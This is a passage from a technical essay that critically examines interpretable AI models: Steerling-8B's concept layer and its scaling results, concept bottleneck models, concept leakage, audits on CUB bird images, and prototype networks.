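Probabilities depend only on differences between scores. Cooking contributes equally to "salt" and "sugar", so it doesn't explain why the model prefers "salt" to "sugar", even though the "salt" column alone makes it look like the main reason for the word. It may explain why the model prefers "salt" to "gravel". The scores for "salt" and "sugar" differ by 2.0, which makes "salt" about seven times as likely. More than half of that difference comes from the residual, and most of the rest comes from an unnamed concept.

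Madsen and colleagues measure *concept contribution* by adding the sizes of the named and unnamed parts of a score and dividing by the total size of all three parts. This gives 5.5/8.0, or 69%, for "salt" and 45% for the difference between the scores of "salt" and "sugar".

Steerling's concept contribution is 87.6%, which leaves about 12% for the residual. The figure includes both named concepts and unnamed ones, which are meant to capture what the named ones miss, so the share a user can read by name could be much smaller. In the example, named concepts account for 49% of the score for "salt" and 5% of its lead over "sugar".

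### What an exact split can show

The three parts always add up to the right score because the residual is defined as the remainder. If the cooking vector in the example were (1, 0) instead of (2, 0), cooking would contribute 1.8 to "salt", the residual would contribute 4.3, and the total would still be 8.0. Random concept vectors would also give an exact split. With the full residual, h̄ equals h, so the concept layer doesn't change any predictions after training. Whether the concepts matter depends on how training has shaped the rest of the network.

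One way to find out is to train without a residual, so that every prediction has to pass through the concepts. Madsen and colleagues tried this with a model of about 1.5 billion parameters. Its loss was clearly higher from the start and never recovered. On HellaSwag, a test that asks for the most sensible of four endings to a description, it scored around 31%, compared with 36% for the model with a residual. Since guessing would score 25%, removing the residual cost nearly half of what the model had learned to do on this test. The team kept the residual. (The vectors for the unnamed concepts were stored in a compressed form, which limits what they can express, so a fuller version might lose less.)

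Guide Labs announced the model in a release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026). A forum post of the same title objects that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The forum post does not test this claim, but the company's own experiments show that the worry is reasonable.

In *steering* experiments, researchers add a concept's vector to the network's internal state while it generates text, to see whether the text moves towards the concept. After the main training run, the split of every score was already exact, but roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added them. Guide Labs then trained the model to respond to added concept vectors. On 72 concepts, the average score for expressing the concept rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2, and the score for text quality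 rose from 0.97 to 1.06.

Concepts can therefore influence what Steerling writes. But the later results show less about its ordinary predictions than they seem to, because the model had been trained to respond to this intervention. Steering also had no overall advantage over putting the concept's name and description in the prompt. Prompting the model before its extra training gave a combined score of 1.156, compared with 1.148 for steering afterwards.

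### Five conditions for inherent interpretability

Madsen and colleagues call a model *inherently interpretable* if its training ensures five conditions:

- *Nativeness*: the variables in the explanation are part of the computation that produces the output.
- *Agreement*: the explanation predicts what will happen if someone changes one of these variables, to within a stated error.
- *Validity*: training has prepared the model for changes of that kind.
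- *Interpretation*: the name and description of each variable match what it encodes.
- *Coverage*: the explained variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the explanation reports the rest.

The first three conditions concern cause and effect, and the last two concern meaning. The paper classifies concept leakage as a failure of interpretation. For example, a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender could meet the first three conditions and still fail on interpretation.

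The split exactly predicts the effects of changes made in the concept layer itself. In the example, setting cooking to zero while keeping everything else fixed, including the residual, lowers the score for "salt" by 3.6. If the model recalculated the residual after the change, the residual would grow by 3.6 and the score would stay at 8.0. Steering acts on earlier layers, and its effects can spread through the rest of the network, so the split does not predict them exactly.

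Steerling has an unusual design because of the validity condition. Most language models write one token at a time from left to right. Steerling is a *diffusion language model*, which is trained to fill in hidden tokens and writes in blocks of 64. To measure how much an input word mattered, a user can compare the output with and without that word. Steerling can process the input with the word hidden because the marker for a hidden token appears throughout its training, whereas ordinary models are not trained on text with missing words.

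The method Guide Labs actually uses for this comparison meets the condition less clearly. It moves in small steps from the marker's vector to the word's vector and adds up the changes in the score. Madsen and colleagues write that the whole path lies within what the model has seen, but the points between the two ends are blends of the marker and the word, which the model never sees in training.

Coverage has no fixed minimum. A model that explained 20% of each prediction could qualify as "inherently interpretable" under a 20% threshold, so the term means little without a stated threshold.

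Madsen and colleagues state that meeting the conditions does not make the entire model understandable. The guarantee covers particular questions, such as how much a concept added to a token's score, but not the 32 transformer layers that produce h. A user can see that the model detected cooking at a strength of 0.9 but not how it computed that number. The same step is hidden in the concept bottleneck models for images. Steerling's final sum is easy to follow in principle, though it can include 160 concepts and a residual for each token.

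### The cost as models grow

To measure how the concept layer affects loss, Madsen and colleagues trained two kinds of language model, one that predicts the next token and one that uses diffusion, each with and without the layer. The models had between about 10 million and 5 billion parameters, not counting the layer. For each amount of computing, C, they trained models of several sizes, using more text for the smaller ones, and estimated the lowest achievable loss. They then fitted a curve in which this loss is proportional to C^α.

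Adding the concept layer changed the exponent α from −0.060 to −0.070 for next-token models and from −0.053 to −0.072 for diffusion models. A more negative α means the loss falls faster as the budget grows. Madsen and colleagues conclude that interpretability imposes "a small, fixed" offset on scaling rather than a growing penalty.

However, the offset is in the exponent, so it does not imply a constant difference in loss. Taken literally, the steeper curves mean that the concept models would eventually reach a lower loss than the ordinary ones. Madsen and colleagues attribute the steepness to the concept layer, which is the same length at every model size and so makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest model but only about 4% in Steerling. The smallest concept models are therefore unusually weak for their budgets, which makes the curve look steeper than it should. These experiments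 show no sign of a growing penalty, but they don't measure how large the penalty is in a model that people would want to use.

The range of computing budgets is also narrower than the paper suggests. It describes experiments across three orders of magnitude, but the budgets it lists for concept models run from 10¹⁹ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of 31. Steerling used 7.6 × 10²², about 250 times the largest of them. The curve fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 nats for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72. Madsen and colleagues present this as a close prediction. It is close for such a long extrapolation, but 0.11 nats is not a negligible difference between language models.

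Nobody knows how much of that miss is due to the concept layer, because Guide Labs did not train an eight-billion-parameter model without it. Other problems may have contributed. For example, the main training run hid too many tokens in its later stages, and scores on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell by about a quarter from their peak before they recovered with further training.

Labelling the data also requires computing. Running Atlas's 0.6-billion-parameter labelling network over 1.5 trillion tokens takes roughly 2 × 10²¹ operations, or 2% to 3% of the computing used to train Steerling. This would be a small addition for a company that trains many models on the same text.

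### Whether larger models are easier to understand

Guide Labs' announcement of its technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), states that capability and interpretability can improve together. In the small models, all four of the team's interpretability measures improved with more compute: concept detection, the separation of named from unnamed concepts, concept contribution, and the match between concepts and tokens.

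The measure of detection is hard to interpret because it is a log loss averaged over all 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given passage. Atlas assigned about eight concepts to each passage in its own held-out test. With that many labels, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same small probability would have a loss of about 0.0023. Steerling's reported loss of 0.002 is, after rounding, too close to this baseline to show that Steerling detects concepts well.

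The other measures did not improve steadily in Steerling. The match between concepts and tokens peaked near 4 out of 5 in the first third of the main run and ended at 3.73. The overlap between named and unnamed concepts rose sharply in the final third. Further training reduced the overlap measure to 1.55, but teaching the model to follow instructions raised it again to 2.86, though it also improved concept contribution slightly, from 87.6% to 89.3%. The earlier figure of 87.6% was a little below the 91.5% predicted by the simplest fit to the small models. A larger budget may make these models easier to read on average, but the training schedule can easily undo the gain.

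### Which Rashomon set Steerling belongs to

Guide Labs compares Steerling with six open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Steerling averages 51.6% on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and mathematics, while the other six models average 57.8%. The gap of about six points is 11% of the others' average, which matches the paper's claim of "within approximately 10%".

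However, the reference for a Rashomon set is a single model, not an average of six, and the tolerance needed to include Steerling depends heavily on which of the six is used. The table shows each model's lead over Steerling in percentage points, before and after the models were trained to follow instructions. A negative number means Steerling scored higher.

| Reference model | Lead before instruction training | Lead after instruction training |
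|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | −3.4 | −5.7 |
| DeepSeek 7B | −2.3 | 3.8 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 8.4 | 21.8 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 8.8 | not compared |
| LLaDA 8B | 10.2 | 21.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 15.7 | 18.1 |

With LLaMA 2 as the reference, Steerling belongs to the Rashomon set at any tolerance. With OLMo 2 as the reference, it belongs only if the tolerance is at least 15.7 points, and few people would call models that far apart equally accurate. Steerling's lead over the two oldest models, LLaMA 2 and DeepSeek, comes entirely from mathematics. On the five other tests, it averages 61.8%, compared with 64.0% for LLaMA 2 and 64.3% for DeepSeek. Steerling's later training included a large share of mathematical text, so these differences are better evidence about the choice of data than about the concept layer.

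The larger gaps in the last column also need careful interpretation, because the second comparison uses a different set of six tests. LLaDA is the closest match to Steerling in that both are diffusion models. Its lead over Steerling grows from 15.6 to 26.1 points on the four tests used in both comparisons, but the whole increase comes from one set of science questions. Guide Labs also took the other models' scores from published reports, whose test conditions may differ from its own.

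These comparisons only loosely concern Rashomon sets because the models learned from different data. A better reference would be a diffusion model of Steerling's size, trained on the same text with the same amount of compute but without the concept layer. Steerling might perform within a small tolerance of that model. If so, an accurate interpretable model would exist among those that can be trained with that much compute. That would be an interesting result, but it would not help a user who can download OLMo 2 today.

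### Whether a fixed concept library narrows the set

Post-hoc explanations can change from one training run to the next. Madsen and colleagues offer their design as a remedy, claiming that it "constrains the Rashomon set during training" because every run uses the same concept library and calculates contributions in the same way.

A fixed library makes explanations easier to compare. If two runs both have a concept called "cooking", a user can compare how much it contributed in each. But the contributions can still differ, as they did in Feng and colleagues' beaver models, which all shared one list of concepts. In Steerling, three quarters of the concepts are also unnamed, and each training run creates new ones.

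The architecture does not exclude any models either. Since h̄ equals h, one could add a concept layer to any transformer of the same shape without changing its predictions, and the residual would contain whatever the concepts failed to explain. Only the extra training losses can narrow the choice of models, by favouring some of the equally accurate ones over others.

One of the smaller experiments by Madsen and colleagues shows this. Early in training, the model's concept scores are unreliable, so the training procedure often replaces them with Atlas's labels. The team compared two schedules for these replacements in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. In one, the share of scores replaced fell to 50% and stayed there, and in the other it fell to zero. The two models had about the same loss and similar scores on MMLU and HellaSwag, but the match between concepts and tokens reached about 3.7 out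 of 5 with the first schedule and stalled near 2.6 with the second.

So two models with the same library and nearly the same accuracy differed greatly in how well their concepts fitted their names, which means the library alone did not determine what the concepts meant. The more readable model was not measurably less accurate, as Rudin's argument would lead one to hope. Although both models contain the same opaque transformer, comparing them gives a more direct example of the Rashomon effect helping interpretability than the comparison with LLaMA or OLMo does.

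To test the claim about the Rashomon set properly, researchers would have to train the same design from several random seeds and compare the models' explanations for the same tokens. If the concept of cooking contributed about as much to "salt" in every run, the explanations would be a fairly stable property of the method. Otherwise, Steerling's explanations would still describe only one arbitrary model.

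### Other designs

Steerling's layer comes from *concept bottleneck generative models*, which Aya Abdelsalam Ismail and colleagues introduced in 2024. Ismail also led the design of Steerling's architecture. These models have one channel for named concepts and a second, unlabelled channel for everything else, and a training penalty keeps the two separate. Researchers have since used the approach for protein sequences and single-cell data. Proteins are an easier case in one respect, because they have only about 20 common amino acids, whereas Steerling chooses among 100,281 tokens.

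John Hewitt and colleagues took a different approach in *Backpack Language Models* (2023). Their model gives every word in its vocabulary several fixed *sense vectors*, which are meant to capture different aspects of the word's meaning. To predict the next word, it adds up the sense vectors of the words so far, each multiplied by a weight that depends on the context. Because context changes only the weight, a sense always pushes the prediction in the same direction, and a researcher can study it once and know what it does everywhere. The senses are unlabelled, so someone has to work out what each one does. An ordinary transformer calculates the weights, and that calculation remains opaque. The model needed 170 million parameters to match the loss of a standard transformer with 124 million, which is a modest increase, but both models are tiny by current standards.

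Language models can also use prototypes. Madsen and colleagues describe PRISM, a 2026 design that makes each prediction from a small weighted mixture of learned prototypes, each corresponding to a group of similar training examples. A user can then trace a prediction to training text through the model's own calculation. Steerling can also retrieve similar training passages, but it uses a separate search index, and its developers claim only that the passages are similar, not that they caused the output.

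These designs all make the last step of a prediction readable but leave the network that feeds it opaque. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the network itself readable in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. They then picked a narrow task, such as closing quoted text in a Python program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, and removed every unit the task did not need. This often left a small circuit that a person could follow step by step, with units that matched natural concepts.

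This comes much closer to the standard of a small decision tree, but only for one simple task at a time, and the drawbacks are far greater than those of a concept layer. At a given size, making the weights sparser made the models less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the team found it hard to keep circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights. Sparse models also take far more computing to train and run than ordinary models of the same ability.

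## Whether people can understand the models that were built

To show that accurate interpretable models exist for images and text, researchers need a model that is both accurate and understandable. They can measure accuracy by counting the model's mistakes on held-out cases, but they have no comparable way to measure whether people understand it.

The size of a decision tree on tabular data roughly indicates how easily people can understand it. A loan officer can easily follow the seven-leaf tree for the credit data. The questions in a 700-leaf tree would be just as clear, but nobody could keep track of them all. Counting leaves works because the columns mean the same thing in a tree of any size.

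The size of a neural network doesn't show how easily people can understand it, because its units have no fixed meaning. The number of concepts or prototypes isn't a reliable measure either, because a model with five concepts is easier to follow than one with 500 only if each of the five scores measures the concept it is named after.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on a measurable definition of interpretability that works across tasks. For concept models, they usually report three substitutes: label accuracy, concept accuracy, and how much label accuracy improves when someone corrects the concepts. Prototype networks have other measures, such as the consistency and stability scores that *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) describes. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) uses two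 automatic measures of how similar two images look, because asking people would have been ideal but was not feasible.

A model can also do well on one reasonable measure of understandability and poorly on another. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (2022), 15 people looked at prototypes for ten ImageNet classes and guessed the class. They were right 98% of the time for ProtoPNet and 55% for ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree. But they found only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's fully useful for identifying the class. People may be able to guess "car" from one recognisable wheel, but the network's prediction also depends on the prototypes they found unhelpful.

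### The opaque encoder

People can read the last step of concept bottleneck models, prototype networks and question-based text classifiers, but not the deep network that produces the scores used in that step. A critic can therefore call the model a black box with a readable summary at the end.

Rudin and colleagues' reply is that people don't need to follow the calculation if they can check its result. Doctors use blood tests in the same way, without working through the chemistry, because laboratories have checked the tests against known samples. This reply holds under four conditions:

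- A person can judge the concept from the image or text without the model's help.
- The score depends on the same evidence that the person would look at.
- Correcting a wrong score changes the prediction in the way the concept's name suggests.
- Somebody actually does the checking.

A radiologist can check a knee x-ray for bone spurs, and a restaurant manager can tell from a review whether the customer liked the food. But nobody can tell from a news article alone whether its claims are true, so a fake-news classifier that depends on that kind of question does not meet the first condition.

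The last condition can fail because automation makes checking optional. In *AnyBottle* (2026), an automated agent named the concepts, and the experiments did not require a person to verify the names. The paper recommends human review before anyone uses such a model for consequential decisions. It also warns that a plausible explanation can lead people to trust a model more than they should.

Donnelly and colleagues showed that laypeople can find and remove prototypes that focus on a bright coloured square. This supports the reply for faults that are easy to see. The second and third conditions are harder to check by eye, because a score can look right and still carry hidden information.

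### A score with two meanings

A small example shows how concept leakage can go unnoticed. Suppose a model has to tell apart equal numbers of zebras, tigers and horses using a single score for "striped". It counts an animal as striped if the score is above 0.5.

| Animal | Really striped? | Score | Prediction | Prediction after setting the score to 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | Yes | 0.95 | Zebra | Zebra |
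| Tiger | Yes | 0.75 | Tiger | Zebra |
| Horse | No | 0.05 | Horse | Horse |

The model is always right about whether an animal has stripes, so its concept accuracy is 100%. Its label accuracy is also 100%, although stripes alone cannot separate zebras from tigers, and a model given only whether each animal has stripes would be right two thirds of the time. The final step has learned to map a stripe score of 0.95 to "zebra" and 0.75 to "tiger". A user might reasonably raise a tiger's score from 0.75 to 1, since the animal is plainly striped, and the model would then label it a zebra.

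Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that continuous scores let a model exploit this kind of information. A more recent measure comes from Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. Their *concepts-task leakage* score for concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

Here ĉᵢ is the model's score, cᵢ is the true answer and y is the label. H(y) is the information needed to identify the label, and I is the *mutual information*, or how much information one quantity gives about another. In the example, identifying the animal takes 1.58 bits. The true answer about stripes supplies 0.92 bits and the model's score supplies all 1.58, so the leakage is 0.66/1.58, or 0.42. A companion measure, *interconcept leakage*, compares the mutual information between two scores with that between the true concepts.

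Parisini and colleagues then compared pairs of models that scored the same on ordinary measures. On one set of synthetic images, two models predicted every concept and label correctly. When the researchers replaced all the concept scores with the true answers, one model matched the accuracy of a final step trained directly on true concepts, and the other fell 67 points short. The true concepts were enough to solve this task, unlike stripes in the example. The second model failed because its final step had learned to rely on the exact sizes of the scores.

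Across eight datasets, the correlation between the leakage score and this loss from correction ranged from 0.49 for skin lesions to 0.84, and it was 0.72 for the bird photographs. The score is therefore useful but does not replace testing the corrections.

A very low leakage score can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports average leakage scores of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model, 0.108 for a probabilistic version and 0.002 for a design called ECBM, from one training run of each. ECBM scored near zero because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so the concepts don't explain the prediction. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) found that the stability of its information-based leakage measure depended on the classifier used to calculate it. The paper tested the measure mainly on synthetic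 data.

### What the bird scores respond to

Koh and colleagues' concept encoder got only 3.4% of the attributes wrong on the CUB bird photographs. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt that such an encoder detects all those attributes in the photographs.

The problem starts with the training labels. Koh and colleagues took a majority vote for each species, so every photograph of a species has the same 112 attribute labels. A photograph in which the legs are hidden is still labelled with the species' usual leg colour. The original annotations, which describe individual photographs, agree with the species-level labels only about 82% of the time. An encoder that predicted only what each photograph showed would therefore score about 82%, so one that scores 97% has to infer some attributes from the species.

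The annotations for individual photographs contain errors, because a single crowd worker labelled each one. But agreement rose only to about 84% among the answers workers were most certain of, so careless labelling is probably not the main cause of the disagreement.

Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers on these individual annotations alone, without the images. The best one identified 37.5% of the birds, compared with more than 70% for common concept models. A model that sees the images could do better with the same concepts, because an image can show how red a wing is, for instance, while the annotation records only yes or no. Still, the gap is large enough to question where about half of the concept models' accuracy comes from.

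To find out, they limited how much of the photograph each concept score could use. They then froze the scores and trained a linear classifier to predict the species from them.

| Area available to each score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image (ResNet-50) | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
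| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Moving from the whole image to 33-pixel patches lowered concept accuracy by 5 points but species accuracy by 29. Much of the information about species in the scores therefore seems to have come from outside the small area where the named attribute would appear. The comparison is imperfect because the patch-based networks differ from ResNet-50 in other ways and a small patch cannot show a bird's size or shape.

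Even a local score can respond to the wrong part. With the species-level labels, 80% of the scores for head attributes peaked near the head, but only 18% of the scores for body attributes peaked near the body. The head identifies the species well, so the network used it to predict the colour of the wings and tail. Training on the individual annotations made the results for the head and body more even, at 59% and 46%, but the figures for the tail and legs were only 8% and 4%.

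The last test used a *concept embedding model*, which represents each concept with a list of numbers and reports a single score for it. The researchers blurred the part of the bird that a concept described. The concept's score, which ranges from 0 to 1, fell by an average of 0.034, only 0.017 more than when they blurred a random area. Yet the blurring changed the predicted species in 19% of cases. A user who checked the scores would have seen almost no change and could not have explained the new prediction.

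### Meaningless concepts

If a model's accuracy depends on its concepts, replacing them with nonsense or irrelevant terms should lower that accuracy. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), using photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. They replaced the concepts with random strings such as "yeoxs" in one test and with terms from Roman law in another. The models still classified more than 85% of the photographs correctly.

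The explanation is simple algebra. Many recent concept models calculate each concept score as a weighted sum of image features, then calculate each class score as a weighted sum of the concept scores. Two weighted sums in a row are equivalent to one. Suppose an image has two features, a and b, and the best score for "dog" is 3a + b. Let the first nonsense concept measure a + b and the second a − b. Then

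2(a + b) + (a − b) = 3a + b

The model recovers the best score exactly, whatever the concepts are called. With enough concepts, the same is true for any number of features.

Other experiments had similar results. In *Concept Flow Models* (2026), a standard concept bottleneck model reached 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 64 random concepts. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that models that add a concept layer to an already trained network do only marginally better than random combinations of the network's features.

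Labelling can cause the same problem without any algebra. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) replaces the concepts of an existing method with phrases like "bird pizza". The method could still classify some images correctly from one or two of these phrases. Its labelling procedure assigns each concept to particular classes, so the class can be inferred from "bird pizza" in the training labels even though the phrase describes nothing in the picture.

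These controls show that high label accuracy is no evidence that the concepts matter, which is a serious problem for any proof by construction that reports only accuracy. Real concept names may still be meaningful. A score for "striped" may follow stripes even if the model could have done as well with nonsense.

### Similar to the network and similar to people

ProtoPNet matches patches by comparing lists of numbers, and two patches with nearly the same numbers may not look alike to a person. The highlighted patch, such as a wing, may also leave out some of the evidence that affected the score, because deep layers of common backbones combine information from most or all of the image.

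*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) had people judge the resemblance in 1,156 pairs, each made up of an important prototype and the patch that a network had matched to it. Some pairs that the network treated as similar looked very different to people. All the later prototype designs in the comparison except TesNet produced less convincing matches than the original ProtoPNet.

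In a stricter test, people predict which image region the network matches to a prototype. In the *DisParQ* (2026) study, 120 participants each answered 21 such questions. They saw pictures of a prototype beside a new image with four marked regions, and chose the region that corresponded to the prototype or "none of the above". The correct answer was the region the network had matched to the prototype. Random guesses would be right 20% of the time, which gives the score a baseline. Participants also rated how consistent prototypes looked, but these ratings have no right answer and record only an impression.

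### Whether explanations help people spot mistakes

Understanding a model should help people tell when it is wrong. In 2022, Kim and colleagues introduced HIVE, an early framework for testing whether visual explanations help people do this. Their studies had nearly 1,000 participants and covered several methods, including ProtoPNet and BagNets. Explanations led people to trust predictions even when they were wrong, and people could not reliably use the explanations to tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

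*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a different task, which involved agents that learn to act by trial and error. In its study, 25 people saw prototypes, which were examples of typical situations and the agent's decisions in them, and another 25 saw no explanation. The prototypes helped people anticipate when the agent would fail but did not make them more confident overall, which shows why a survey of users' confidence would be a poor test of understanding.

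The two findings are compatible. People may learn where an agent tends to fail by seeing its typical situations, but an explanation for a single photograph may give them little reason to doubt a particular answer. The second study was also small, and its result may not carry over to image classifiers.

The evidence on text classifiers is more limited. The human studies tested only whether Steerling's concept names and the answers to Ludan and colleagues' questions made sense. A test of understanding would show people correct and incorrect predictions, with and without the concept scores, and measure how often they caught the mistakes. It would also need a third condition with only the text, because readers can often judge a short review for themselves.

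### What the repairs cost

Rounding every concept score to 0 or 1 removes the information in the score's exact value. In the striped example, the model would then treat zebras and tigers alike, and its accuracy would fall from 100% to 67%. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) reports that rounding substantially reduced a standard concept model's accuracy on birds. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls rounding an ad hoc way to create the bottleneck that the ordinary design was supposed to have.

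However, rounding the scores to yes or no does not remove the information in the pattern of answers. When Saralajew and colleagues rounded the scores of a jointly trained bottleneck and fitted a new classifier to them, species accuracy fell only from 69.0% to 68.5%. A network can still encode the species in 112 yes-or-no answers by marking attributes as present that the photograph doesn't show.

Another fix is to give more weight to concept accuracy during training. Parisini and colleagues found that this reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and that too much weight made the models worse at predicting the label.

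Tapli and colleagues inserted a non-linear step between the image features and the concept scores, so the two weighted sums no longer merge into one. With random words as concepts, accuracy on the 100 ImageNet classes then dropped by about 25 points. The extra step makes the concepts matter more, but the model with random words was still right more than half the time. *Concept Flow Models* instead arranges the concepts in a hierarchy, which lowered accuracy with 64 random concepts from 90% to 75%.

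The table compares models that use real concepts with less restricted ones. In the first two rows, the less restricted model is an ordinary linear classifier on the same image features. The researchers reduced the loss in both rows by training the concept model to imitate that classifier.

| Restriction | Images | Less restricted | More restricted | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept layer with a non-linear step | 100 ImageNet classes | 91.3% | 85.5% | 5.8 |
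| Concept layer with a non-linear step | Places365 scenes | 47.3% | 35.4% | 11.9 |
| Scores from 33-pixel patches only | CUB birds | 72.1% | 42.8% | 29.3 |
| 22 named concepts, no unnamed ones | CUB birds | 73.3% | 47.6% | 25.7 |

Users can also repair some prototypes themselves. In *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), users flag a prototype that mixes two things and sort its patches into two groups, and the software splits it into two prototypes. The users then judge whether each new prototype is more consistent than the original. Splitting makes prototypes easier to name, but it depends on users noticing the mixture.

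### The case for some leakage

The last row of the table comes from Espinosa Zarlenga, who argues that some leakage is useful because real lists of concepts are usually incomplete. If a list of animal attributes leaves out scales, for example, a model that uses only the list will have trouble recognising reptiles. Users are unlikely to accept a large loss of accuracy, so he thinks the extra information should stay in the model, but in a place where it does not interfere with corrections.

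He tested this on birds with only 22 named concepts. One model used them alone, and a second added 500 unnamed activations. The second model's training also penalized it for predicting the wrong species after all the named concepts had been set to their true values, which taught the final step to respond to corrections. This model was 25.7 points more accurate than the smaller one, its concept scores were about as good, and it benefited more from corrections. For a given species, the two models' five largest weights overlapped by 4.3 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.5 for two copies of the smaller model trained from different seeds.

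Espinosa Zarlenga asks why the larger model would not be interpretable if the smaller one is. The results do show that corrections can work despite leakage, which critics often claim makes them useless. But comparing the five largest weights reveals little about the other 517, and many small contributions can outweigh a few large ones. Much of the extra accuracy must come from information that the 22 names do not describe. A partial explanation may be well worth having in practice, but a model that needs 500 unnamed activations to be accurate is not evidence that a fully readable model would be accurate.

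Parisini and colleagues give a medical example in which the difference matters. Suppose a model recommends cancer treatment using named features of a local biopsy, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which those features cannot show. If the score for tumour grade also encodes the model's estimate of the spread, a doctor who corrects the grade may change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade. An unnamed channel would keep that estimate separate from the grade, though the doctor still could not see what the channel encoded.

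### A stricter Rashomon set

A Rashomon set defined by label accuracy alone includes all these models, whether or not their concepts mean anything. Feng and colleagues also count concept errors, which excludes models that get many concepts wrong. Their rule does not exclude the zebra and tiger model, which has zero concept error because a score of 0.75 counts as a correct "yes".

Each further condition either shrinks the set or leaves it the same size. The table applies two such conditions to four models from the CUB audit. The reference is the most accurate of the four, and the tolerance is five percentage points. The third column shows whether a simple classifier can come within five points of the model's accuracy using its concept scores. All four models have concept accuracy above 90%.

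| Model | Species accuracy | Recoverable from the scores? | Each score limited to a small patch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding model | 76.9% | No (69.7%) | No |
| Jointly trained bottleneck | 72.6% | Yes (69.0%) | No |
| ResNet-50 concept scores with a linear classifier | 72.1% | Yes | No |
| 33-pixel concept scores with a linear classifier | 42.8% | Yes | Yes |

Three of the models are within five points of the best. If the prediction must also follow from the visible scores, two remain. If each score must also come from a small part of the photograph, none remains, because the only model that meets this requirement is 34 points less accurate than the reference. The comparison is rough because the first two models used whole photographs and a smaller backbone, while the last two used cropped photographs. The last requirement is also too strict for attributes such as body shape.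 It would be fairer to require that a score fall when someone hides the relevant part of the bird, but the concept embedding model failed that test and the audit did not apply it to the two middle models.

The evidence that people can understand the knee x-ray models is stronger than for the bird models. Koh and colleagues' independent bottleneck learned its final step from the true concept values, so that step could not learn a hidden code from the encoder's scores. The model still matched the black box, and because its concepts cover nearly everything that affects the grade, extra information was less necessary than in the bird models. To test whether the encoder's bone spur score depends on the spurs themselves, researchers could hide them on an x-ray and check whether the score falls.
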